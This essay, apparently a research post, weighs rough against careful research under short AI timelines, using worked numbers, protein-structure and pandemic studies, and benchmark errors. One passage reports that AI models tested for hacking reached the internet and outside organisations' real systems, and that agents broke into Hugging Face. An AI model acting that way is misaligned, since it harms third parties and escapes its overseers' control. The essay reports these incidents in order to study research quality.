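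Some questions can't be settled by a quick experiment. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about these in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*. When his staff got stuck on a side question, he would ask whether they wanted to spend another 100 hours on it or write down their best guess, list the question as open and move on. Sometimes the 100 hours were worth it, and over the years GiveWell got to nearly all the open questions. For a broad question like where to donate, he aims for the least rigour that would still make his answer the best one available. He measures rigour by how many hours a critic would need to show that a conclusion is badly wrong or much less certain than its author claims. GiveWell's first target was about ten hours for a smart critic who didn't know the subject.

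That is a good question to ask before publishing, although a murky argument could also take a critic ten hours to work through. The measure works only if the author explains the reasoning plainly, which Karnofsky also asks for. He aims his advice at people who are already too thorough. He thinks most people who write about big questions cite evidence they haven't looked at carefully and then publish, and his advice to them would be very different.

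Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to its whole safety programme. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compare methods that could give strong theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time with improvised, experiment-based methods that will be ready sooner, "but with rough edges". They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach that developers could put in place quickly if they had to, and they concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already build models.

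Shah and colleagues can tolerate methods with rough edges because they also assume that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. A method with a hidden flaw should then start to fail on a slightly stronger model, where researchers can catch it, before it fails on a much stronger one. These small steps could still come quickly, and Shah and colleagues warn that if AI speeds up research, people may have very little time to notice a problem and react. They also don't propose to skip careful testing of rough methods. For safeguards against misuse, they want a separate team to attack the defences, with extra advantages such as full knowledge of how the defences work.

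### Ten weeks against four

Suppose a careful study takes 10 weeks and has a 95% chance of being right, while a rough one takes 4 weeks and has a 70% chance. These numbers are illustrative. If errors are easy to spot, the researcher can repeat the study until it comes out right, which takes on average

10/0.95 = 10.5 weeks by the careful route

4/0.7 = 5.7 weeks by the rough route

This assumes that a second rough attempt has the same 70% chance of success as the first, which is doubtful if the shortcut itself caused the mistake. But she could do one rough study and switch to the careful method if it fails, which takes 4 + 0.3 × 10.5, or 7.2 weeks on average. Starting with the rough study is still faster than starting with the careful one, and would be even if each result needed a separate check, unless the check took nearly 13 weeks.

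The gain depends on the deadline. The table shows the chance of having at least one correct result by a given week, assuming errors are easy to spot and the researcher repeats the same kind of study.

| Weeks available | Rough | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 0% |
| 8 | 91% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 12 | 97% | 95% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

From the tenth week on, the rough and careful routes are about equally likely to have produced an answer. The rough route still usually frees several weeks for other work, but a deadline that late is no longer a reason to choose it.

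Now suppose nobody notices errors. The researcher believes every result and moves on to the next question. In 20 weeks, she completes five rough studies, of which on average 3.5 are right and 1.5 wrong, or two careful ones, of which 1.9 are right and 0.1 wrong. Let H be the harm a wrong result does, measured against the good a right one does. The rough studies are worth 3.5 − 1.5H and the careful ones 1.9 − 0.1H. They are equal when

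H = 1.6/1.4 = 1.14

| Harm of a wrong result (H) | Five rough studies | Two careful studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.6 |

If a wrong result has no effect, rough work achieves nearly twice as much as careful work. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right result does good, careful work achieves more than three times as much. The break-even ratio of harm to good depends heavily on how often the rough study is right, assumed here to be 70% of the time. The ratio drops to about 0.8 at 65% and rises to 1.6 at 75%, and few researchers know their own error rate to within five percentage points.

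Most real cases fall between the two extremes, because people catch some errors and miss others. If they catch three-quarters of the errors before any harm is done, the break-even H is four times as high, about 4.6. If they catch nine in ten, it is about 11.

When someone must make a decision within eight weeks, the careful study can't finish in time, so the rough result only has to be better than no result. If the decision-maker will act on it, it is worth having as long as 0.7 − 0.3H is above zero, which means the harm H must be below about 2.3. If H is higher than that, it would be better to tell the decision-maker that nobody knows. The deadline therefore roughly doubles the harm at which rough work is still worthwhile.

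### What makes a wrong result cheap

Rough work is a good choice when people can find its errors and undo any steps they took because of it, and when few others build on it.

Errors are easiest to find when researchers can check their work against something other than their own judgement. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a forum post, singles out research that people can evaluate through repeated experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes trying to test his own research in this way. He chooses a distant goal, such as making models believe that nobody is testing them, and then finds an objective task that researchers can study today as a stand-in. If his work doesn't help with the task, he learns that early. Researchers have no such task for judging whether all the evidence together shows that the next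 system is safe.

Missing an error may not matter much if somebody else catches it. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) simulated a field in which 9% of the effects researchers might test were real. In each run, researchers did 100 experiments. They either repeated every significant result before publishing it, or published straight away and left the field to repeat only the results that attracted interest. Both approaches found about the same number of real, interesting effects, but repeating results before publication took about ten more experiments. When a good theory guided the search, it took up to 40% more effort, because there were more significant results to repeat.

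The second rule does better because most findings interest nobody, so checking them is wasted effort. By the simulation's figures, about four in ten first-round positive results are false, and the field still does well. But the simulation counts only experiments, so it leaves out what people do with a false result before anyone repeats the experiment. It also assumes that the field repeats the interesting ones. With only two or three years left, safety researchers can't count on false results doing no harm in the meantime, or on anyone repeating the experiments that matter.

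The psychologists Shiffrin and Wagenmakers disagree, in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, about how much harm weakly supported results do. Shiffrin thinks readers ignore most of them and follow up the few that look important, and that this is how science advances. He makes an exception for results with immediate benefit or harm to society, and much AI safety work is meant to have immediate benefits. Wagenmakers fears that a literature can become so full of false findings that nobody can tell which results deserve a follow-up.

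That fear is more serious when research is cheap to produce. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a reader who can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. Let ρ be the chance that the paper is right, D the damage from using a wrong result and c the cost of checking. Checking is better than trusting when

c < (1 − ρ) × D

By this rule, a reader should check a rough study that is right 70% of the time whenever the effort of checking is less than 30% of the possible damage. For a careful study that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 5%. A rough study therefore shifts some of the work from its author to its readers. If six readers each spend a week checking the four-week study, they use up the six weeks its author saved.

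Readers don't gain time when papers become easier to write. In Kuhle's model, as the effort of writing falls towards zero, the share of papers that anyone checks also falls towards zero, and readers end up believing established authors and ignoring everyone else. Achim (2026) gets a similar result for peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Editors partly judge a submission by how ambitious it is, and AI makes ambitious-looking papers easy to produce, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak ones. Past a certain point, the amount of checked knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if editors respond as well as they can.

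Both models are theoretical, and both imply that the problem would ease if AI also made checking take much less work. So far, the figures Achim collected suggest that reviewing isn't keeping up. Submissions to Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, rose by about 20% in 2025. In one widely used submission system, the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Safety researchers who publish on forums don't depend on journals, but they still need colleagues with time to read their work. An author who plans to let readers find the mistakes should therefore first consider who those readers will be.

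Undoing a step is often harder than it looks. Cotra could decline to renew a quick grant that went badly, but a published claim is harder to take back. Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that people go on believing results after a journal retracts them, and that a failed replication doesn't seem to reduce citations of the original. To make their second rule safe, they propose that journals publish unrepeated findings provisionally, with a ban of perhaps a year on citing them or reporting them in the news. If another laboratory confirmed the finding, its researchers would become co-authors. If not, the journal would publicly withdraw it.

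Rough work is harder to justify when many people rely on it, because the author has to take care only once, however many people use the result. The spread of errors isn't enough to explain this, since correct results spread too. Take H = 1, where rough work was slightly ahead. On average, a careful result is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per user and a rough one 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so care adds 0.5 per user. The six weeks that care takes could instead produce one and a half more rough studies, worth 0.6 in total if each has one user. So a rough result is the better choice if it has one user, and a careful one is better if it has two or more.

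*PANINI-DR* (2026) provides a small test with AI research agents, which reuse their own findings as they go. The agents answered 73.3% of 150 questions correctly when a review step checked each finding before they could reuse it, and 57.3% when the researchers switched the review off. Part of the gain came from extra research that the reviews prompted. With review, the agents also processed more than twice as much text. The unchecked agents gave about 1.8 times as many right answers for the same amount of text. If the amount of text is the only constraint, the unchecked agents are the better choice when a wrong answer does less than about 80% as much harm as a right one does good.

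People who build on the same faulty result will all make the same mistake, so they can't discover it by comparing their results. Kuhle calculates a threshold for the case where readers ask an AI what most papers on a question conclude. If independent papers are right 80% of the time, the AI's summary of a large literature is reliable as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers repeat one AI model's answer. Above that share, the summary is wrong whenever that model's answer is wrong.

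### Five kinds of work

An exploratory experiment meets all three conditions as long as it stays in the researcher's notebook. Nanda doesn't mind believing something false at this stage, provided he keeps trying to disprove it. Once he has a definite hypothesis, he wants numbers and randomly chosen examples, and when he publishes he wants the limitations stated clearly. He guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. Perez allows two to four weeks or more between getting the main results and publishing, because writing up shows which experiments are missing. A researcher's own later work also counts as building on the experiment. Perez favours speed over tidy code until the untidy code slows the project down.

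A **shared evaluation tool**, such as a test for deception that several teams run on their models, fails two of the conditions. A faulty test still produces a number, and the number looks like any other. Many teams may then compare models by it. On the other hand, all of them have to wait while its author is being careful. Suppose the tool stops being useful T weeks after work on it begins, because AI has moved on or transformative AI has arrived. With H = 1 and nobody finding the errors, the careful version is better for each user when

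0.9 × (T − 10) > 0.4 × (T − 4)

which means when T is more than about 15 weeks. Even someone who expects transformative AI within a year should therefore take the ten weeks. In the fourth week, the author can give the unfinished version to two or three colleagues and ask them to break it, for instance by running it on models that they have deliberately trained to deceive.

Shah and colleagues define a **safety case** as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It is the clearest example of work that needs care, since an error in it may not come to light until the system is released. Acting on a result is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above H/(1 + H). If wrongly declaring a system safe does 100 times as much harm as rightly declaring it safe does good (H = 100), that chance has to be above 99%, so even the careful study in the example isn't reliable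 enough. Wrongly concluding from a rough argument that a system is dangerous does much less harm, because it causes a delay that the company can end when better evidence arrives. A company can therefore reasonably stop on rough evidence, but should need very good evidence to go ahead. It also makes sense to write a rough draft of the safety case months before the system exists, because the draft will show which evidence is missing while there is still time to collect it.

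A public forecast becomes less useful as it ages, which is a reason to publish quickly. Other forecasters can look for faults in the method within days, but nobody can check the prediction until its date has passed. A correction won't reach everyone who read the first version, and some readers may already have left a degree because of the forecast. Rough modelling is acceptable if forecasters show it, but they should put most of their care into the one sentence that people will repeat. Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell kept more of its donors once its staff could answer their questions well for an hour, and a forecaster could try answering a sceptical colleague's questions for that long before publishing.

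An early draft of a law can be rough, because consultation and amendment exist to find its faults and anyone can still throw it away. After enactment, it may take a court case to expose a mistake and another vote to correct it. But legislators may be willing to act for only a few weeks after a frightening incident, and a rough text that is ready then is more useful than a careful one that arrives the following spring. The best answer is to write the careful text before the incident. If nobody has done that, the drafters can include an expiry date or a compulsory review after two years. That makes the law easier to undo, although by then companies will have spent two years building around its requirements.

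## What haste does to the quality of research

In the example of the four-week and the ten-week study, haste lowered the chance of a right answer from 95% to 70%. Those figures were illustrative, and the case for rough work depends heavily on them. Real figures are hard to get. Fast projects may also be easier than slow ones, or have better people working on them, and in most fields nobody can score how well someone carried out a study. Structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is an exception.

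### Racing to publish protein structures

Biologists deposit the protein structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed 20,434 of these structures, each the first released for its protein, to test whether competition to publish first makes scientists work faster and worse.

They measured speed as the time from when a team X-rayed its protein crystal to when it deposited the structure, which averaged 1.7 years in ordinary laboratories. This leaves out growing the crystal, often the slowest step. They measured quality by combining three scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the finished model predicts a tenth of the data that the team had set aside, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The level of detail is a physical property of the data, so a better-written paper can't improve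 it.

Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein could identify a race when a second team had already deposited the same or nearly the same protein by the time the first team's structure came out. That happened with about 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories. But scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not there is one, so Hill and Stein also estimated how attractive each protein would have looked beforehand. They used facts a researcher could know at the start, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other papers would cite the structure within three years.

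They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking with proteins near the bottom. Those near the top were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished these structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a median structure down to about the 24th percentile.

The gap in quality could arise without haste if important proteins were harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only 10%. Careless scientists might also prefer famous proteins, but about three-quarters of the gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher. In that comparison, the difference in speed was too small to be sure of.

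Hill and Stein's best comparison is with the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they had less reason to fear a rival. They spent slightly longer on the attractive proteins. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more attractive, but much less steeply than in ordinary laboratories. If that smaller decline reflects how hard the proteins are, competition caused the remaining 0.4 standard deviations of the decline in ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein think this is probably an underestimate, since the consortia may compete a little too.

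| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive against unattractive proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months | 0.7 standard deviations |
| The same, minus the pattern in the consortia | More than 4 months | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Human proteins, which attract more races, against others | About 2 months | 0.2 standard deviations |
| Biologists told to expect a rival, against those told to expect none | 6 months out of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

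The last row comes from an experiment in which Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that almost certainly nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and were a little less likely to say they would repeat key experiments or run extra ones. When Hill and Stein put the same questions to 8,237 researchers in fields from ecology to optics, expecting a rival lowered the score for planned checks in ten of the eleven groups.

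Oddly, people would save a third of the time and give up so few checks. They may have meant to work harder on the project or drop other ones, which would save time without rushing the work. They may also have been unwilling to admit to cutting corners, and only about one in ten of the biologists replied. The archive records what people did, and it shows a much larger loss of quality.

Together, these results are good evidence that haste itself makes work worse, and I have not seen a better attempt to separate its effect from other causes. They concern rivalry for credit, though, and someone hurrying to meet a deadline may cut different corners. They also suggest that haste does the most damage to work on the most important questions, since those are the ones people race to answer.

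The consortia were also much faster overall than the ordinary laboratories, and their structures were as good or better. They took 0.6 years on average between X-ray and deposit, over a year less than the laboratories took. They saved time without skipping checks, because they seldom stopped to write a paper, had about eight people on each structure instead of five, and tended to pick simpler proteins.

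### What later correction cost

A blurred protein structure can still be correct and may show roughly what the protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes finer detail. By one common rule, about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse for drug design.

Other teams eventually repaired most of the damage. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best later version, about 75% of the loss they attributed to racing disappeared. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1. Each improved structure cost about as much as the original, roughly $120,000, because a team that wants a sharper structure usually has to grow a new crystal and start again. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could get a good structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. Someone else then spends a year producing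 the good one, so the field uses 18 months of work instead of 12.

They put the total cost of such repairs since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The middle of that range is about what the Human Genome Project cost. The range is wide mainly because it is hard to tell which repeated structures were repairs. Some teams would presumably have redone a structure anyway for their own purposes, so I put little trust in the upper end. But the total leaves out the cost of any drugs that came years late.

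Haste does much less harm when other people can add to the result. Hill and Stein contrast the biologist with an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed and covered only half of them, a rival could have added the rest without repeating his work. An alignment researcher who tests a model on 300 examples can add 700 more later. But if she trained the model on contaminated data, every result from it has to be redone.

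### Medical research in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is closer than structural biology to the situation that AI safety researchers think they are in, because doctors needed answers within weeks. *Following the science?* compares COVID-19 papers with papers on other subjects that four leading medical journals published in the first months of 2020. Pairs of reviewers rated each paper for risk of bias, meaning faults of method that could push the result in one direction. They rated 33% of the 54 COVID-19 papers as low risk, against 73% of the others. Both groups came out in the same journals over the same months, so the difference can't be due to weaker journals or changing standards.

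The weaker evidence in early studies of a new disease could still be due to something other than haste. Many of these studies are bound to be small and lack a proper comparison group, however patient the researchers are. Editors may also have knowingly accepted weaker studies because doctors had no other evidence.

In a larger review, *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung and colleagues compared 686 COVID-19 articles with earlier articles from the same journals. The median time to acceptance fell from 110 days to 13, and quality scores were lower for every type of study. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, a study whose methods a journal had approved in advance, criticises the review for not adjusting for other differences between the two groups, since the COVID-19 trials may simply have been at an earlier stage. It also suggests that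 trial design during the pandemic was no worse than usual and may have been better in some respects.

Papers about the pandemic were weaker on average, and journals accepted them about eight times as fast, but this evidence does not isolate the effect of haste. The designs of clinical trials may not have been weaker. I suspect that is partly because a trial must have a written plan before it starts, so there is less for a hurried researcher to leave out.

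### Mistakes in AI research

The evidence from AI is thinner. Organisations in the field report their mistakes but rarely compare hurried with unhurried work, so most of these reports show only that errors occur and how long they last.

METR's time horizons are probably the most quoted numbers in the debate about timelines. METR released a new version in January 2026 and corrected it within about seven weeks. METR (2026) explained that it had made a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a statistical model from fitting noise. The fix lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. METR does not blame the mistake on speed.

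The error did little harm to forecasts. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut puts a model five to six weeks further back on the trend. The other uncertainties in METR's estimates are much larger. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the January range was 2.3 times the estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the other 26. These estimates are rough work in the sense used here, and METR disclosed them when it released the numbers.

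Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that companies use to compare models, had worse faults that lasted longer. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. In February OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. At least 59.4% of the 138, or at least 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

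Neither figure shows that anyone hurried. SWE-bench Verified is called "Verified" because programmers had already screened its problems by hand, a check that many benchmarks skip. The faults still remained for about a year and a half, while companies kept quoting the scores. A wrong answer key is hard to notice because the result looks the same as a model failing a hard problem.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to look for dangers in a new model from several months to, in some cases, a few days. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient testing, some of it automated. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing. On that account, a test lasting a few days would have missed them, unless newer methods find such abilities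 faster. Nobody has published a comparison of short and long tests on the same model, so it is unknown how much the shorter tests miss.

The most serious of these cases came to light in July 2026. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking ability on practice targets, with the models' safeguards deliberately switched off. In three incidents, models got onto the internet and into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company had supplied.

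The earliest incident was in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic went back through its logs only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. By that measure the tests were extremely reliable, but the incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

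Anthropic does not say that the people who set up the tests were rushed. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also wrote that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance", which it gave as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown. This criticism of the whole industry's pace may well be right, but it doesn't show whether another week would have exposed the faulty configuration.

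### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on the other side comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. He would count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues have accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

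The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The usual signs of bad code hardly changed. The company accepted 85% of the changes, down from 91%, and the share that only undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The typical change nearly doubled in length, so people had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

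He and colleagues found that output doubled without a drop in quality, but that pressure had little to do with the increase. Output barely moved when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a given developer started using AI tools, kept rising as that person used them more, and had doubled after about nine months. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These developers worked faster mostly because they had better tools, not because they were rushing, so the study can't show that haste is harmless.

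The company did cut back on human review. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to look at and could not keep up, so the company moved much of the reviewing to automated tools. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality when the people who used to reject bad changes read a smaller share of them.

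He and colleagues say they found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm. Their measures would miss code that works today but that nobody will understand next year. They also chose a favourable case, a company with many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools. In the company's older code, which is harder to change safely, AI produced only a small gain that could have been due to chance.

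Other organisations seem to be reviewing less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once, had fewer than 30% of their changes reviewed by a human in some periods, compared with about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

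### What error rate to assume

None of these studies counted how often hurried researchers reached a false conclusion, so the 70% in the example can't be taken directly from their data. Hill and Stein's results do allow a crude guess. Suppose that a careful study is right 95% of the time, that a study is right whenever its quality clears some bar, and that quality follows a bell curve. In their comparison with the consortia, scientists spent about a fifth less time and produced work 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would lower the chance of being right to about 89%.

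At those rates, modest haste is a fairly good choice. In 40 weeks, a researcher could finish five hurried eight-week studies or four careful ten-week ones. If nobody catches the errors, the hurried studies are better as long as the harm from a wrong result is less than about 1.9 times the benefit of a right one.

The four-week study saves three-fifths of the time, whereas the loss of 0.4 standard deviations was for saving one-fifth. If each further fifth lowered quality by another 0.4 standard deviations, the study would be right about 67% of the time, close to the 70% in the example. I wouldn't put much weight on this agreement, because the simpler comparison, within ordinary laboratories only, found a loss of 0.7 standard deviations for a saving of 11%. Extrapolating that loss to a saving of three-fifths would make the four-week study almost always wrong.

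The 95% for the careful study may also be too high. More than a quarter of the ordinary papers in those four medical journals did not earn a low-risk rating, and people had checked SWE-bench Verified by hand. The table shows how much this matters for the four-week and ten-week studies, still assuming that nobody catches errors. It gives the value of H, the harm of a wrong result relative to the good of a right one, at which the two studies are equally valuable. Rough work is better when H is lower than that.

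| Careful study is right | Rough study is right | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 1.14 |
| 95% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.73 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.62 |

If careful work is less reliable than people think, the case for rough work is stronger, unless people overestimate rough work by the same amount. Researchers should skip the checks that rarely catch anything and keep the rest. Few people know which checks are which, because few record what each one has caught.

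The break-even H also rises if others catch errors in time, and the cases suggest that this depends on who uses the result. METR's mistake was in a number that many people study closely, and it lasted weeks. The faulty test environment went unnoticed for three months, the benchmark errors for about a year and a half, and the poor protein structures for three years on average. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years can count on a correction that takes weeks, but not one that takes three years, and most research gets far less attention than METR's chart.

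Researchers can estimate their own error rates by carefully repeating a sample of their rough studies. But if three out of ten are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Estimating a 30% error rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 repeats, far more than most researchers will do in a career. Researchers therefore can't check an argument for rough work that depends on the difference between 70% and 75%, and it should persuade only someone whose H is well below the break-even point on any plausible figures.

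## How haste can send effort in the wrong direction

Careful, correct research can still do harm. Suppose a team spends two years on a reliable way to make AI systems obey their owners, and a dictator is the first to use it. Or suppose the method works well enough that a company releases a system it would otherwise have held back. Neither harm would count towards the team's error rate, because the mistake was in choosing what to work on. A milder mistake is to do useful work while overlooking something much more useful. The nearsightedness Ord describes explains why people choose the wrong work when a threat is distant, and haste may lead to the same mistake when it is near.

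### Schmied's argument

Elias Schmied made a short argument from this worry in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, a forum post from June 2026. He argues that people in AI safety are very unsure whether they do net good or net harm, so they need to judge their own work well. But the harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it, and the less room they have to ask whether it is the right goal. Other things being equal, he concludes, they should try less hard.

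Most warnings about overwork concern burnout, but haste can misdirect the effort even of someone who never gets tired. Schmied thought Anna Salamon's essay on emergencies was the closest existing piece to this argument, though on his admittedly crude reading she assumes that genuine safety work is always good.

He gave many examples of safety work that might backfire. A bad law can make things worse. Rules that concentrate control of AI in a few hands make tyranny easier, while spreading control widely makes misuse easier. Activists can turn people against their own cause. A lot of safety work makes a human dictator armed with AI more likely relative to an AI takeover, and the dictator might be worse. AI systems may be able to suffer, in which case techniques for controlling them could do great harm or set them against us. Weak research can give companies and the public a false sense of security.

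Safety research can also speed up AI. People have raised this concern about training models on human ratings, interpretability and tests of what models can do. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He doubts several of the concerns he lists and only wants people to stop ignoring them. The contribution to these companies is hard to ignore because they now lead the race that many safety researchers want to slow. People still disagree about whether the world would be safer without them.

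The argument applies most strongly to longtermists, people whose main aim is to improve the far future. They have to worry about many more side effects than someone who pays for malaria nets to save children now, who can be fairly sure of helping. Schmied finds it odd that longtermists also tend to push themselves hardest.

The weakest step is the claim about distorted judgement. Schmied doesn't cite a study for it, but writes in a footnote that the effect is well known in psychology and that an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the sentence stating it. He also suggests, more speculatively, that the brain may treat wishes and beliefs as the same kind of expectation, so that even a determined person couldn't fix the problem just by deciding to be objective.

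### Karnofsky's odds

To show that the sign is uncertain, Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin asked him whether people could be reasonably confident that a well-defined safety project does good, perhaps 60 to 40, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky said. He expected the odds to get closer to even as people discovered more considerations they had overlooked.

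He illustrated this with research on detecting AI systems that scheme against their makers. Other researchers might get excited about it and drop an approach that would have worked, or a company might decide that the problem was solved. Someone might do excellent safety work but annoy the one person whose cooperation mattered. He thought anything that touches policy has close to a 50% chance of doing harm, because it either centralises or decentralises power, and nobody knows which is safer.

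The rest of the conversation makes the remark less bleak. Karnofsky was talking about effects over billions of years, and he agreed that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for people with narrower aims. Wiblin had suggested those odds for how people might judge alignment, interpretability and security work 20 to 50 years from now, though he thought most individual pieces of work would turn out not to matter at all. Karnofsky also called AI safety a great cause and urged listeners to look for jobs in it.

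He also agreed that doubling the whole field's effort would probably do better than 51 to 49. Suppose 100 projects each have a 55% chance of doing good, and all the effects are the same size. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is about an 82% chance that the good ones outnumber the harmful ones. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 55%. The average result is the same in both cases, but a field whose members all follow one forecast into the same few projects takes a much bigger gamble.

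While Karnofsky was building GiveWell, people told him it was a crazy thing to do if he understood the AI situation. He thinks GiveWell's success later brought a lot of benefits for AI safety. He is judging his own project, and one case proves little, but it is a fair example of an option that someone in a hurry would have rejected.

### What a small loss of judgement costs

Let E be the amount of effort and q the chance that the work does good. If the good and the harm would be equally large, the expected net value is

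E × (q − (1 − q)) = E × (2q − 1)

With E = 1 and q = 55%, this is 0.10. Suppose someone raises their effort by 40%, say from 40 hours a week to 56, and the extra hours are as productive as the others. If their chance of doing good stays at 55%, the net value rises to 0.14. If it falls to 53.6%, the net value is 1.4 × 0.072, which is 0.10 again, so the extra 16 hours add no net value. The table shows the break-even point for other starting chances. All the numbers are illustrative.

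| Chance of doing good at normal effort | Net value | Chance at which 40% more effort gains nothing | Fall needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 50.7% | 0.3 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 53.6% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 57.1% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 67.9% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 78.6% | 11.4 |

At 90%, haste would have to damage someone's judgement a lot before the extra hours stopped being worthwhile, but at 55%, a decline too small to notice would be enough. Karnofsky's odds leave almost no margin for worse judgement.

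If most projects make no difference, as Wiblin thinks, every net value in the table shrinks by the same factor, so the break-even chances don't change. Short timelines don't change them either, because they increase the good and the harm alike, as with rough work.

Choosing better projects is worth most when work is about as likely to do harm as good. Raising the chance of doing good from 51% to 52% doubles the net value, which would otherwise take twice as much work. Raising it from 90% to 91% adds only 2.5%. Someone who spends a tenth of their working time asking whether they are doing the right thing makes up for the lost work if this raises their chance of doing good from 55% to about 55.6%. If they start at 90%, they have to reach 94.4%.

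There is little direct evidence on how much urgency lowers the chance of choosing a worthwhile project. Hill and Stein measured how racing affected the quality of protein structures, but nobody disputes that those structures are worth solving, so their results don't show whether haste leads people to choose the wrong projects. The question may never have a good answer in AI safety, because people would have to know which projects did harm in the long run. Karnofsky is right that researchers can now see whether they have solved the problem they set themselves. But a team that builds a filter against harmful requests can count how many get through, not how many model releases the filter encouraged.

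The example shows that a person who puts their odds of doing good near 55% can justify 40% more effort only by claiming that the extra effort won't cloud their judgement enough to lower those odds by even a percentage point or two. Few of the people who urge others to hurry make that claim explicitly. The example doesn't show that anyone should work less.

### Replies to Schmied

One reader thought that individual bias might not matter if the group acts sensibly, as in a court, where the prosecution and the defence are biased in opposite directions and the better argument is supposed to win. Schmied replied that a group needs some way of finding out that it is wrong. A business that misreads its customers loses money until it has to stop, but nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-run future. He also guessed that the most influential people tend to work hardest, and on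 his argument those people have the least reliable judgement.

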